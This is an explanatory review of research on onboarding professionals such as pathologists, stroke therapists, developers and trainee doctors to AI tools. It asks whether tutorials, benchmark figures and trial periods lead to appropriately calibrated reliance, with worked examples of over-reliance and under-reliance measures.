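# Onboarding professionals to AI tools: do tutorials, benchmark references and trial periods build appropriate trust?

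## What would it mean to trust an AI tool the right amount?

Onboarding is everything that an employer, a developer or a colleague does to introduce a person to an AI tool before and during their first use of it. The tool may be a program that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, a model that scores loan applications or an assistant that writes code. Five methods are common. A tutorial is a set of lessons on what the tool does, often with practice cases. A benchmark reference is a performance figure paired with a comparison, such as human experts' results on the same cases. In a demonstration of benefit, a vendor or manager shows future users the tool doing a useful job. A colleague's recommendation is the opinion of someone who already uses the tool. A trial period gives professionals a limited time with the tool before they or their employer commit to it.

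All five can make people use a tool more. It is less clear that they help people tell its good advice from its bad advice, a skill that a doctor or a loan officer needs.

### Trust, reliance and adoption

In everyday talk about "trusting" a tool, people don't distinguish between trust, reliance and adoption. Trust is a person's belief that the tool will help them in a situation where it could fail. Reliance is what the person does with the tool's advice. Adoption is how many people use the tool and how often, regardless of how good the resulting decisions are. A hospital where every radiologist opens the tool each morning has high adoption, even if half of them ignore what it shows.

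The distinction between trust and reliance is usually credited to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. In this account, a person's beliefs about a machine shape their attitude towards it, which shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the action, so an operator may trust a machine but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) argues that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people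 do with advice.

In a 1994 experiment, Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. The information brought users' confidence closer to the system's real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023).

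Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust means trusting the machine beyond that level, as the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did when they failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake, distrust, and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

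A single overall level of trust is rarely enough, though. A tool that is right in 90% of routine cases and 50% of unusual ones is right 80% of the time overall if routine cases are three times as common. A user who expects 80% accuracy on every case is right about the average but trusts the tool too little on routine cases and too much on unusual ones. Lee and See therefore add two properties to calibration. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how much that trust relates to a particular function or situation rather than the whole system. Fully calibrated trust matches the tool's performance both overall and on each kind of case. It depends on the user's mental model, which is their understanding of what the tool does, where it is strong and where it fails.

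Lee and See's practical advice begins with "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They want designers to show a machine's past performance and how it varied with the situation, trainers to teach its expected reliability, and organisations to pay attention to gossip about it among users. Their list includes forerunners of benchmark references, tutorials and colleagues' recommendations. They offered all of this advice as tentative, and the part about gossip is based mostly on research into trust between people.

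### Four outcomes of a piece of advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept it or reject it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) uses the two error labels in this way. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the other two cells, taken together, as a common definition of appropriate reliance, with the warning that the literature does not define the term well. Two rates follow from the table:

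$$\text{over-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong advice accepted}}{\text{all wrong advice}}$$

$$\text{under-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{right advice rejected}}{\text{all right advice}}$$

Researchers need both the under-reliance rate and the over-reliance rate, because a person can bring the first to zero by accepting all advice, or the second to zero by rejecting all of it, without using any judgement. The under-reliance rate also slightly overstates the problem, because it counts a doctor who ignores a correct suggestion but reaches the same diagnosis alone. Strictly speaking, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice that would have improved the decision, so to measure it researchers have to know what the person would have decided unaided.

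Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define it broadly as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. A narrower definition, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking, separates the cause from the result. A doctor who carefully examines a wrong suggestion and still accepts it has over-relied without showing automation bias. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, the concern dates from early studies of computer decision aids, whose users tended to follow advice even when it was clearly incorrect or irrelevant. Expertise doesn't reliably protect against it. Lee and See describe experiments in which people handling several tasks monitored automation poorly, and a repeat with highly experienced pilots gave the same result.

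### Onboarding A and onboarding B

A hypothetical example shows how far adopting a tool can differ from making good decisions with it. A professional handles 100 cases with a tool that is right in 80 of them. Each time, they either accept the tool's answer, which counts as adoption, or reject it and work the case alone. Working alone, they may still reach the same answer as the tool. They are right in 70% of the cases where they reject the tool's answer.

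| | Before onboarding | After onboarding A | After onboarding B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 60 | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| All answers accepted (of 100) | 68 | 92 | 80 |
| Under-reliance rate | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Over-reliance rate | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82.4 | 81.6 | 90 |

Before onboarding, the professional gets 60 cases right by accepting good advice. They work another 32 alone and get 70% of those right, which adds 22.4 for a total of 82.4. The same calculation gives 81.6 after A (76 + 5.6) and 90 after B (76 + 14).

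Onboarding A raised acceptance the most but made decisions slightly worse. The professional would have got 70% of these cases right without the tool, so each additional right answer they accept adds an average of 0.3 correct decisions, and each additional wrong answer they accept loses 0.7. With onboarding A, they accepted 16 more right answers, which added 4.8 correct decisions, and 8 more wrong answers, which lost 5.6. Onboarding B added the same 4.8, plus another 2.8 because the professional accepted 4 fewer wrong answers.

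The verdict on A depends on what rejecting advice involves. Many experiments use tasks with only two possible answers, such as "grant the loan" or "refuse it", where anyone who rejects a right answer must be wrong. With the same acceptance figures, the professional makes 72 correct decisions before onboarding, 80 after A and 92 after B. A now looks like an improvement, though it only brings the professional up to the score the tool would reach on its own. B is well ahead under either convention.

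Schoeffer and colleagues work out the general case for tasks with two possible answers. Suppose a tool is right in seven cases out of ten and a person follows seven of its ten recommendations. The person's final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven they follow, and a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong should expect 58%. Even knowing how much accuracy changed doesn't tell us how people's use of the tool changed. The paper sketches two hypothetical interventions that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. In the first, people follow the tool 30% of the time instead of 50%, and every recommendation they follow is correct. In the second, they follow it 90% of the time and override only correct recommendations.

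### A measure that records the first answer

Schemmer and colleagues object to simple rates of acceptance because these mix persuasion with coincidence. If a doctor had already reached the right diagnosis, agreeing with the tool tells an observer nothing about reliance. Their remedy is to have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They drop every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, and compute two ratios from the rest. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person started out wrong and the advice was right:

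$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right}}{\text{first answer wrong, advice right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person started out right and the advice was wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right}}{\text{first answer right, advice wrong}}$$

The pair (RSR; RAIR) is called the appropriateness of reliance. Each number runs from 0 to 1. A perfect score on both is a theoretical goal, because some of a tool's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot.

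The measure leaves out a lot of data. If the professional in the invented example is right 70% of the time on every kind of case before seeing the advice, they start out wrong in 24 of the 80 cases with right advice and right in 14 of the 20 with wrong advice. RAIR is calculated from those 24 cases and RSR from those 14, so the other 62 are not used.

In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 crowdworkers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the tool's verdict, and the other half also saw which words had influenced it. With the highlighted words, RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant difference. RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not statistically significant. People took more of the good advice without clearly taking more of the bad. The same two ratios would also work for evaluating a tutorial or a trial period, though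 this experiment did not test onboarding.

The paper also proposes counting reliance as appropriate if the person and the tool together do better than either would alone. That is a reasonable goal for a workplace but a coarse way to compare two kinds of onboarding. With the professional scoring 70 alone and the tool 80, all three columns of the invented example pass, including A.

Schoeffer and colleagues point out two problems with asking people to answer first. In many real settings, nobody decides independently before the AI's recommendation appears, and people may cling to a first answer once they have given it. RSR measured in a laboratory may therefore overstate how well people will do when they later see the tool's answer from the start.

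### Why questionnaires and usage logs miss the difference

Trust questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." A professional could sincerely give the same higher rating after A as after B, because in both cases they accept much more of the tool's advice than before, and the rating doesn't show which advice they accept. In the hotel review experiment, trust averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale without the highlighted words and 4.40 with them, so the questionnaire did not reflect the nine-point rise in RAIR.

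Self-reports partly predict behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system correlated moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), which accounts for about 18% of the variation. But that measure counts agreement with the advice regardless of whether the advice was right, and A produced a lot of agreement.

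Usage logs, by contrast, record behaviour directly, but they usually don't record who turned out to be right. A manager who reads the log from the invented example sees acceptance rise from 68 to 92 after A and only to 80 after B, and will probably choose A. Usage figures from workplace pilots have the same limit. Some measures used in research also don't depend on whether the tool was right. *Knowing About Knowing*, a 2023 paper that adopts RAIR and RSR, also reports the agreement fraction (the share of final decisions that match the tool's) and the switch fraction (the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the tool's answer). For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift towards what the tool says. A valuer who puts a house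 at 300,000, sees the tool's 400,000 and settles on 350,000 has given the advice a weight of one half.

A score that accounts for correctness can still hide a rise in over-reliance if it adds the right answers accepted to the wrong answers rejected. By that measure, the invented professional scores 72 before onboarding and 80 after A, although their over-reliance rate has doubled. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a real example, in which natural-language explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the gain as a sign that people had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

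The two kinds of success can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people whose explanations only pointed to features of the case, and a lower RSR than people given no explanation. The intervals are wide (0.3 to 32.9% higher for the first, 1.0 to 24.6% lower for the second), so the size of both effects is very uncertain, but the pattern is close to that of onboarding A.

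### What a study needs

To tell A from B, a study needs cases with known right answers. A biopsy can settle whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour, but there may be no comparable way to check a marketing plan or a difficult personal decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about moral advice. For that kind of work, researchers have to rely on graders or agreed standards, and the four outcomes become matters of degree.

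The study also needs enough cases in which the tool errs. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, 100 ordinary cases contain about five errors, too few to estimate anyone's over-reliance rate well. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was right 86% of the time in general, but they picked the 16 reviews so that half of its advice was wrong, which gave them more cases for measuring RSR. However, participants therefore saw a much less accurate tool than the one the researchers had built, and people who notice frequent errors may grow more suspicious than they would at work.

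The last requirement is a comparison group. People get better with practice, and cases may be harder one month than the next, so a change after onboarding may have nothing to do with onboarding. Randomly assigning some professionals to a different introduction, or to none, addresses this problem if everyone then faces comparable cases.

Current practice meets these conditions unevenly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance, ten RAIR and nine RSR, but only eight reported under-reliance. Twenty had participants decide before they saw the advice. The review left out experiments that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the wider field probably measures reliance less rigorously than these counts suggest. Formulas also differ. The review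 divides both over-reliance and under-reliance by all cases of initial disagreement, while others divide over-reliance by the cases where the advice was wrong and under-reliance by those where it was right, so a rate of 20% in one paper may not be comparable with 20% in another. Most of the work also looks at one-off interactions, which leaves open how reliance changes once people get used to a tool.

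Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowdworkers, and a result could reverse with professionals. If onboarding A changed acceptance in exactly the same way for everyone, a person who is right in only half of the cases they work alone would go from 76 correct decisions out of 100 to 80. A professional who is right in 70% would go from 82.4 to 81.6, and a specialist who is right in 90% would drop from 88.8 to 83.2. A would help people who are right less than two-thirds of the time on their own and harm those who are right more often. An experiment with novices could therefore find that A improves decisions, but a hospital that adopted it on that evidence would make its best doctors less accurate.

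## What do professionals ask for before they use an AI tool?

To learn what onboarding should cover, researchers have often started by asking the people who will use the tool. Most of these studies are interviews with about 15 to 25 professionals. That is enough to learn what questions people have and why, but not to estimate how common each view is in a profession.

### Pathologists and the second opinion

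In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them predictions from a neural network that helps diagnose prostate cancer from tissue samples. This let the researchers hear both the questions the pathologists arrived with and those they thought of when they saw real output.

A lot of research on explaining AI deals with single decisions, such as why a model called one patch of tissue cancerous. The pathologists wanted much more than that. They asked for general facts about the tool, and they wanted them before they started. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, sort these requests into four groups. (The 2021 paper is mainly about the tutorial that the team went on to write.)

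| What pathologists wanted to know | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities and limitations | How well does the tool do overall, and on tissue that people find hard to judge? |
| Functionality | Does it take the patient's history into account? |
| Medical point of view | Which doctors labelled the training cases? Does the tool grade strictly or leniently? |
| Design objective | Did its developers tune it to miss few cancers or to raise few false alarms? Did they build it to work alone or with a pathologist? |

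The "point of view" is perhaps the least obvious item. The severity of prostate cancer is difficult to grade and pathologists often disagree, so a model trained on one group's labels can pick up that group's habits. If a pathologist is hesitating between two grades and knows that the tool tends to grade high, they have reason to discount it when it suggests the higher grade and to take it seriously when it suggests the lower one. They could not learn this tendency from a single accuracy figure. Knowing the design objective helps in a similar way, because a tool that rarely misses a cancer may also raise many false alarms.

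The pathologists compared this to what they know about colleagues. When they ask a colleague for a second opinion, they have a sense of that person's medical perspective and standards, and of how well these fit their own way of diagnosing. They wanted a similar understanding of the tool.

The pathologists also needed to know about errors that no human expert would expect. Cai and colleagues give the example of a model that marks one half of a single gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy. A pathologist would never do this, so working with colleagues doesn't prepare anyone for it. A user who encounters such an error without having been warned may stop trusting the tool on cases where it is reliable.

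### A tutorial for stroke therapists

For *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) wrote a tutorial with the kind of information the pathologists wanted and observed how people coped with it. The participants were 12 health professionals, ten of them physiotherapists or occupational therapists with experience of stroke patients, and four students of medicine, nursing or therapy. In online interviews of 60 to 80 minutes, a researcher took each participant through slides about a tool that assesses how well stroke patients perform their exercises.

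The first part of the tutorial explained that therapists have limited time with each patient and little numerical data on how the patient is moving. The tool estimates the positions of the patient's joints and assesses whether the movement reaches its full range, whether it is smooth, and whether the patient compensates, for example by using the shoulder and trunk to move a weak arm.

The second part explained how developers build and test such a model. This one was trained on 300 recorded exercises by 15 stroke survivors, using one therapist's labels as the right answers. According to the slides, which also gave its scores, the model agreed with that therapist about as well as a second therapist did.

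The third part covered explanations of the model's output. It began with an image classifier that recognised huskies by the snow around them, to show how an explanation can reveal that a model is right for a bad reason. It then introduced three kinds of explanation: the measurements that mattered most to the output, what would have to change for the output to flip, and similar past cases. Participants ranked similar cases as the most useful for getting to know a tool.

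Partway through the second part, the researchers showed participants the measurements from a new case and asked them to guess the tool's three outputs. Three of the 16 got all three right, nine got two, two got one and two got none, an average of 1.8. The tutorial presents each output as a choice between two values, so random guessing would average 1.5, and about two in 16 people would get all three right. One sample case makes this a crude test, but it gives little sign that people could predict the tool's behaviour after hearing how it works, although most said they followed the general idea.

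Familiarity with technology did not help participants guess correctly. They had rated their familiarity with devices such as laptops, activity trackers and voice assistants on a seven-point scale, and the ratings had a weak negative correlation with the number of correct guesses (r = −0.31, p = 0.23), which could easily be chance. The occupational therapist with the highest rating, 6.2, guessed nothing correctly, while the one with the lowest, 3.2, guessed everything correctly. An appendix lists the first therapist's score as perfect instead of zero. If the appendix were right, the correlation would be about 0.07, and the conclusion would be the same. These results don't support letting the staff most familiar with technology skip the tutorial.

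### How accurate is accurate enough?

Lee and colleagues expected that once participants knew how well two therapists agree, they could name the lowest score at which they would consider using the tool. Most found this hard, but nine named a figure: three said 80%, two said 85% and four said 90%. One of those who said 90% added that they didn't know whether it was possible.

The tool scored 82% for range of motion, 79% for smoothness and 77% for compensation, so it met only the lowest of these thresholds, and only for range of motion. The tutorial had just described it as comparable with a second therapist. If that was right, those who wanted 90% were probably asking, without realising it, for more than a human colleague could deliver.

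A speech therapist said that 70 to 80% accuracy might be enough if therapists use the tool as a reference and make the final assessment themselves, but that a tool working independently should reach at least 95%. The lower standard makes sense if therapists catch the tool's mistakes. A therapist prone to automation bias will accept many of them, and then 70 to 80% is too low.

Part of the difficulty lay in the score itself. The tutorial used the F1 score, a common measure in machine learning that few people outside the field have met. For a tool that looks for faulty movements, it is

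$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{faults caught}}{2 \times \text{faults caught} + \text{false alarms} + \text{faults missed}}$$

F1 doesn't count the correct movements that the tool rightly passes, so it is not the share of judgements that are right. If 20 of 100 movements are faulty, a tool that catches 16 of them and raises 4 false alarms has an F1 of 80% and is right 92 times. If 80 are faulty, a tool that catches 64 and raises 16 false alarms also has an F1 of 80%, but it is right only 68 times. A therapist who asks for "at least 80%" could get either result.

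### Learning to trust a tool as one trusts a colleague

Participants said it would have helped to have something to compare the score with. They asked how closely therapists agree with each other, and how well the tool does on particular conditions, on borderline cases and in messy surroundings, such as with the camera in a different position or a second person in the picture. These interviews could not establish whether human comparison figures improve decisions. Participants also wanted to be told plainly how much time the tool saves, how much it improves therapists' decisions, and whether patients do better.

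The therapists also wanted a trial period. Lee and colleagues began each interview by asking how they come to trust their colleagues, and the answers resembled what they later wanted from the tool. They said they trust colleagues who have relevant experience, give consistent and reliable information, and are honest and approachable, which they learn by working together over many sessions. One participant said that trust in AI takes time to build, just as it does with colleagues.

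Therapists also consider a colleague's reputation, and three participants said they would trust a tool more after hearing good reports from colleagues at several sites. Such reports might increase trust without making that trust more accurate. Two participants wanted the tool tested in more than one hospital, which would provide stronger evidence than opinions.

Some requests go beyond what people would ask of a colleague. Several participants wanted people inside and outside the hospital to keep auditing the tool regularly after the trial period. One of them thought an audit should also check whether therapists were using the tool correctly. This request comes closest of any in the study to addressing appropriate reliance, because it concerns the user's decisions as well as the tool's.

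Participants also hoped the tool would learn from their feedback and from up-to-date data. This could make it more accurate, but it also complicates the comparison with a colleague, because a therapist who has spent a month learning where the tool fails may have to start again after an update. This is a good reason to keep auditing the tool.

Therapists also look for colleagues who share their goal of helping patients get better, but developers had trained this model for a different goal, to reproduce one therapist's assessments. One participant asked whether the model's standard for a correct movement could adapt to the patient's condition, as a therapist's would.

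### Developers who run their own trials

Software developers are a useful comparison because they know more about computers than most doctors do and can often check a tool's work by running it. For *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 developers at one large technology company in July and August 2022. All of them had used GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a person typed. For a week before the interview, participants noted moments when the tool pleased, disappointed or surprised them, and they then described these moments to the researchers.

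The developers' concerns resembled those of the health professionals. They judged the tool by its practical benefits, especially time saved, and didn't mind imperfect code if they could easily fix it. They wanted to know how it worked and what it did with private data. They also wanted it to serve their own goals, and one developer worried about losing their "programming muscles". Trust also depended on the stakes. One participant would trust Copilot for a proof of concept but not in production.

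Unlike the therapists, who saw only slides, these developers already used the tool in their work. They had found little reliable information on what it was good at, so they worked it out by trial and error. One tried to break it to find its limits. Another watched how it handled routine tasks and, after seeing it do something ten times, felt confident it could do it again.

This kind of self-made trial can lead to under-reliance. One developer got an unhelpful multi-line suggestion early on and decided to stop reading multi-line suggestions, and so would have missed any good ones that came later. The same developer said that it takes three good recommendations to build trust and one bad one to lose it. Taken literally, this remark means that a tool that is right three times out of four would never earn lasting trust, even if its mistakes were easy to fix. Only one person said this, but Wang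 and colleagues found more generally that bad experiences affected trust more than good ones.

### When use comes before onboarding

The pathology and stroke studies assume that someone introduces professionals to a tool before they use it, but professionals often start using general-purpose language models without an introduction. In *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, a 2026 survey in Luxembourg, all 25 respondents had used a language model for some purpose, though only five used one to support clinical decisions. Twenty-two had no formal training in AI. In *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, based on 2024 interviews with 22 American physicians, ten described themselves as self-taught.

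Between March and June 2026, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in Germany (*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, 2026). Fifteen of them used AI daily or several times a week, mostly through free tools on their own devices. They used it mainly to suggest diagnoses they might have missed.

The pathologists compared getting to know a tool to getting to know a colleague, but some of these trainees used AI because no colleague was there. One explained that in hospital you simply call the senior physician, whereas in general practice you are on your own and more inclined to ask AI. Seven of the 17 trainees thought that being alone in such a broad job made it more tempting to accept answers uncritically. Three admitted that a model's answer had strongly influenced them.

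Most of the trainees had come across false information, contradictions or invented references. They checked answers against guidelines and their own knowledge, but one pointed out that you need to know enough about a subject to notice that something is wrong. Doctors are most likely to ask about things they don't know, which is where checking against their own knowledge works worst. The trainees wanted structured teaching on AI as part of their specialist training. Respondents to *Investigating expectations and needs regarding the use of large language models*, a questionnaire at Bavarian university clinics, also called for more education and specialised training, and overwhelmingly thought their institutions were poorly equipped to introduce the technology.

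Developers' requests have changed along with their tools. Coding agents now plan work, edit files and run commands by themselves, so developers have to judge actions as well as suggestions. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers considered agents suitable for straightforward, well-described tasks but not for complex ones. The developers enjoyed using agents as long as they stayed in control. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked 203 developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. Some answers called for greater reliability, and more than half called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible.

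These safeguards reduce the harm when a developer misjudges an agent's action. Unlike a performance figure or a tutorial, they help the developer tell good actions from bad ones in advance only by making it easier to see what the agent is doing.

### Wanting information and using it well

These findings show what professionals want, but not whether getting it would improve their judgement. The interviews with pathologists, therapists, developers and the German trainees didn't compare people's decisions with and without the information they had asked for. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed participants using the tool in practice. Some participants also doubted that they knew what to ask. One therapist said that users without a technical background don't necessarily think to check whether a tool is trustworthy.

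A popular feature may increase use without helping people calibrate their trust. After their interviews, Wang and colleagues showed 12 other developers mock-ups of new features, including a dashboard with figures such as time saved and the share of suggestions accepted. Several developers thought the dashboard would help them calibrate their trust, but one of these said that seeing the time saved would make them depend on Copilot more. That figure doesn't show which suggestions are wrong. Another participant feared that confidence ratings on individual suggestions would lead people to accept some without thinking and reject others that were good.

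Satisfaction is also a poor guide to quality. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians assessed answers to complex medical dilemmas, and their satisfaction did not correlate with objective measures of citation quality. Doctors' satisfaction with onboarding might also be a poor measure of how good it is.

Experienced users' own habits need testing too. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although earlier research had found that agents' code can pass its tests and still not work.

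Knowing about a tool's failures doesn't necessarily make people careful either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and approve more actions, so the survey can't show that the knowledge made anyone careless.

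## Do tutorials written by a tool's developers help experts decide when to rely on it?

After asking pathologists what they wanted to know about its prostate cancer tool, the Google team wrote a tutorial to answer their questions. The team gave it to 20 pathologists, who graded biopsies with and without the tool (Cai et al., 2021).

The tutorial was a slide deck that the pathologists read before they started. It explained the slide viewer's controls, the amount of data the model had learned from, the information the model receives, and the qualifications of the pathologists who labelled the training cases. It also compared the model's strengths and weaknesses with those of general pathologists and suggested how to use the tool accordingly. The grading was spread over eight weeks, and the pathologists received a short summary of the deck each week.

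### From performance figures to a rule

Developers usually describe a model's performance with figures such as precision and recall. For a tool that marks cancer, precision is the share of marked areas that are cancer, and recall is the share of cancers that the tool marks. The pathologists didn't know how to use these figures, partly because they didn't know their own precision and recall. If a tool finds 90% of a certain kind of tumour, a doctor who finds 70% of them should rely on it more than a doctor who finds 98%.

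Meanwhile, the engineers had begun comparing the model with general pathologists working unaided. The model was much better, for example, at telling grade group 1 from grade group 2. Grade groups rank how aggressive a prostate cancer looks, and group 1 is the mildest. Pathologists tended to put some group 1 cancers in group 2.

Even this comparison didn't give pathologists a way of working with the tool. They cared about the direction of an error, because grading too high and grading too low have different consequences for the patient. They also wanted figures that started from their own impression. Accuracy is usually measured from the true grade, for example as the share of true group 2 cancers that a doctor grades correctly. But a doctor looking at a biopsy knows only that it looks like group 2 to them, and wants to know how likely it is that they, or the model, are grading too high.

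Some made-up numbers show why this matters. Suppose that 50 of 100 biopsies are group 1 and 50 are group 2. A pathologist leans towards the wrong group on 20 of the group 1 cases and 5 of the group 2 cases. The model is wrong on 5 of the group 1 cases and 10 of the group 2 cases. When it calls group 1, it is therefore right 45 times out of 55, a precision of 82%. If the model's errors are unrelated to the pathologist's, the two will disagree 34 times:

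| Disagreement | Cases | Model right | Pathologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist leans to 2, model calls 1 | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| Pathologist leans to 1, model calls 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

When the pathologist leans toward group 2 and the model predicts group 1, the model is right 67% of the time. That is less than 82% because the pathologist's impression is also evidence. The model is still right twice as often as the pathologist in these cases, so its prediction is worth considering. When the pathologist leans toward group 1 and the model predicts group 2, the model is barely more reliable than the pathologist. Neither the model's precision nor its recall would show this difference.

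The team turned its real comparison into a rule that doctors who are unsure between groups 1 and 2 should consider the AI's suggestion carefully when it calls group 1, so that they don't grade the cancer too high. The rule covers only one kind of disagreement, and only when the doctor is already in doubt. Doctors are expected to think again, but they don't have to agree with the AI.

A doctor can follow such a rule sensibly and still be wrong in some cases. In the made-up example, a pathologist who switched to group 1 in all 27 cases would accept wrong advice nine times, which counts as over-reliance under the usual definition. *In Search of Verifiability* instead proposes "strategy-graded" reliance, where accepting advice is appropriate if the person can expect the AI to do better than they would. By that standard, all 27 decisions were appropriate. This is fairer to the doctor, who has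 to decide before anyone knows the answer. A hospital should still count the nine errors, because they affect patients and the expectation behind the rule could be wrong.

### Questions the developers couldn't answer

The team couldn't tell pathologists how the model handled the difficult tissue they had asked about, such as crushed samples or the cribriform pattern, in which the cancer looks like a sieve. The team's labels recorded each cancer's grade, which the model had to predict, but not these subtypes, so nobody could calculate the model's accuracy on them. Labeling the subtypes would have taken a lot of experts' time, and the team postponed it.

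The developer came back to the idea when the model stopped improving and the engineers wanted to find out where it was making mistakes. They had cases labelled by subtype, mainly to improve the model, and the labelling also gave the tutorial's writers the figures they needed.

Different engineers had built different parts of the model and each knew of different quirks, so the writers had to collect them. Engineers also struggled to describe the model in terms that meant something to a doctor. When the team asked another group's engineer what information a model used, the engineer said "images and metadata". The team then asked which inputs a doctor would normally consider that the model did not receive. The engineer mentioned the progression of the disease over time, an answer a doctor can act on.

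Some of the pathologists' questions led the team to change the model itself. Doctors can review and dismiss a false alarm, but nothing draws their attention to a tumour the tool has missed. The pathologists reacted much more strongly to missed tumours than to false alarms, so the team tuned the model to miss fewer. It also collected more examples of tissue that pathologists find tricky and retrained the model on them.

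Cai and colleagues conclude that developers should start writing onboarding materials early, before they have finished the model. Their experience also gives buyers a reason for caution, because a vendor whose tutorial omits a tool's performance on difficult cases may never have measured it.

### Did the rule improve anyone's grading?

*Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment* reports the main study, which used biopsies from two American laboratories. In this fully crossed study, each pathologist graded the same biopsies with and without the tool. According to Cai and colleagues, pathologists using the tool agreed more often with specialists in urological cancer, worked faster and felt more confident. But all the pathologists had seen the tutorial, so the comparison can't show how much the tutorial contributed.

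At the end, 17 of the 20 pathologists answered questions about the tutorial. Many considered the rule its most valuable part. Nine brought it up when asked what they remembered and found useful, and eight didn't. Cai and colleagues then compared the accuracy of these two groups:

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled the rule (9) | 71% | 78% | 7 points |
| Did not recall it (8) | 69% | 72% | 3 points |

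The gap between the groups was statistically significant with the tool (p = 0.003) but not without it (p = 0.48), which makes it less likely that the nine were simply better pathologists.

As Cai and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison doesn't show that the rule caused the gain. They made it after the fact, without randomly assigning pathologists to remember the rule. Those who remembered it may have been more conscientious, and so may also have studied the tool's output more closely. Pathologists may also have remembered the rule because it had already helped them several times. The most important figure is the four-point difference between the two gains, and the paper gives no significance test for it. The scores also don't isolate the biopsies on the border between groups 1 and 2, the only ones the rule concerns.

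A better test would give half the pathologists the deck with the rule and the other half the same deck without it, then compare their decisions on borderline biopsies. Because the rule nudges doctors towards the milder grade, the test would also have to count how often it led a pathologist who was about to grade a group 2 cancer correctly to mark it down.

The pathologists' comments suggest that the tutorial both raised their overall trust in the model and helped them judge particular cases. One said they might have ignored the model if they hadn't known how well it agreed with specialists, and another said they would have trusted its grades less without the background information. Such information raises trust in all of the model's grades, including the wrong ones. Other comments described knowledge that can help a doctor tell good advice from bad. One pathologist remembered to pay attention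 when the tool called group 1 and they were considering group 2. Another found it helpful to know that the tool sometimes mistakenly highlighted artefacts, which are flaws in the sample.

### Forgetting and refreshers

Almost half of these experts didn't mention the tutorial's main advice, although they had received a summary of the deck every week. Some may have remembered the advice but not listed it, and others probably never reread the summary. One admitted that they should have gone back to it after using the tool for a couple of weeks.

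Another said the material was hard to absorb without seeing how the tool is used. Sending the same slides again before the first case wouldn't solve this. A short introduction, a few real cases and then the full tutorial might work better, though the study didn't test this order.

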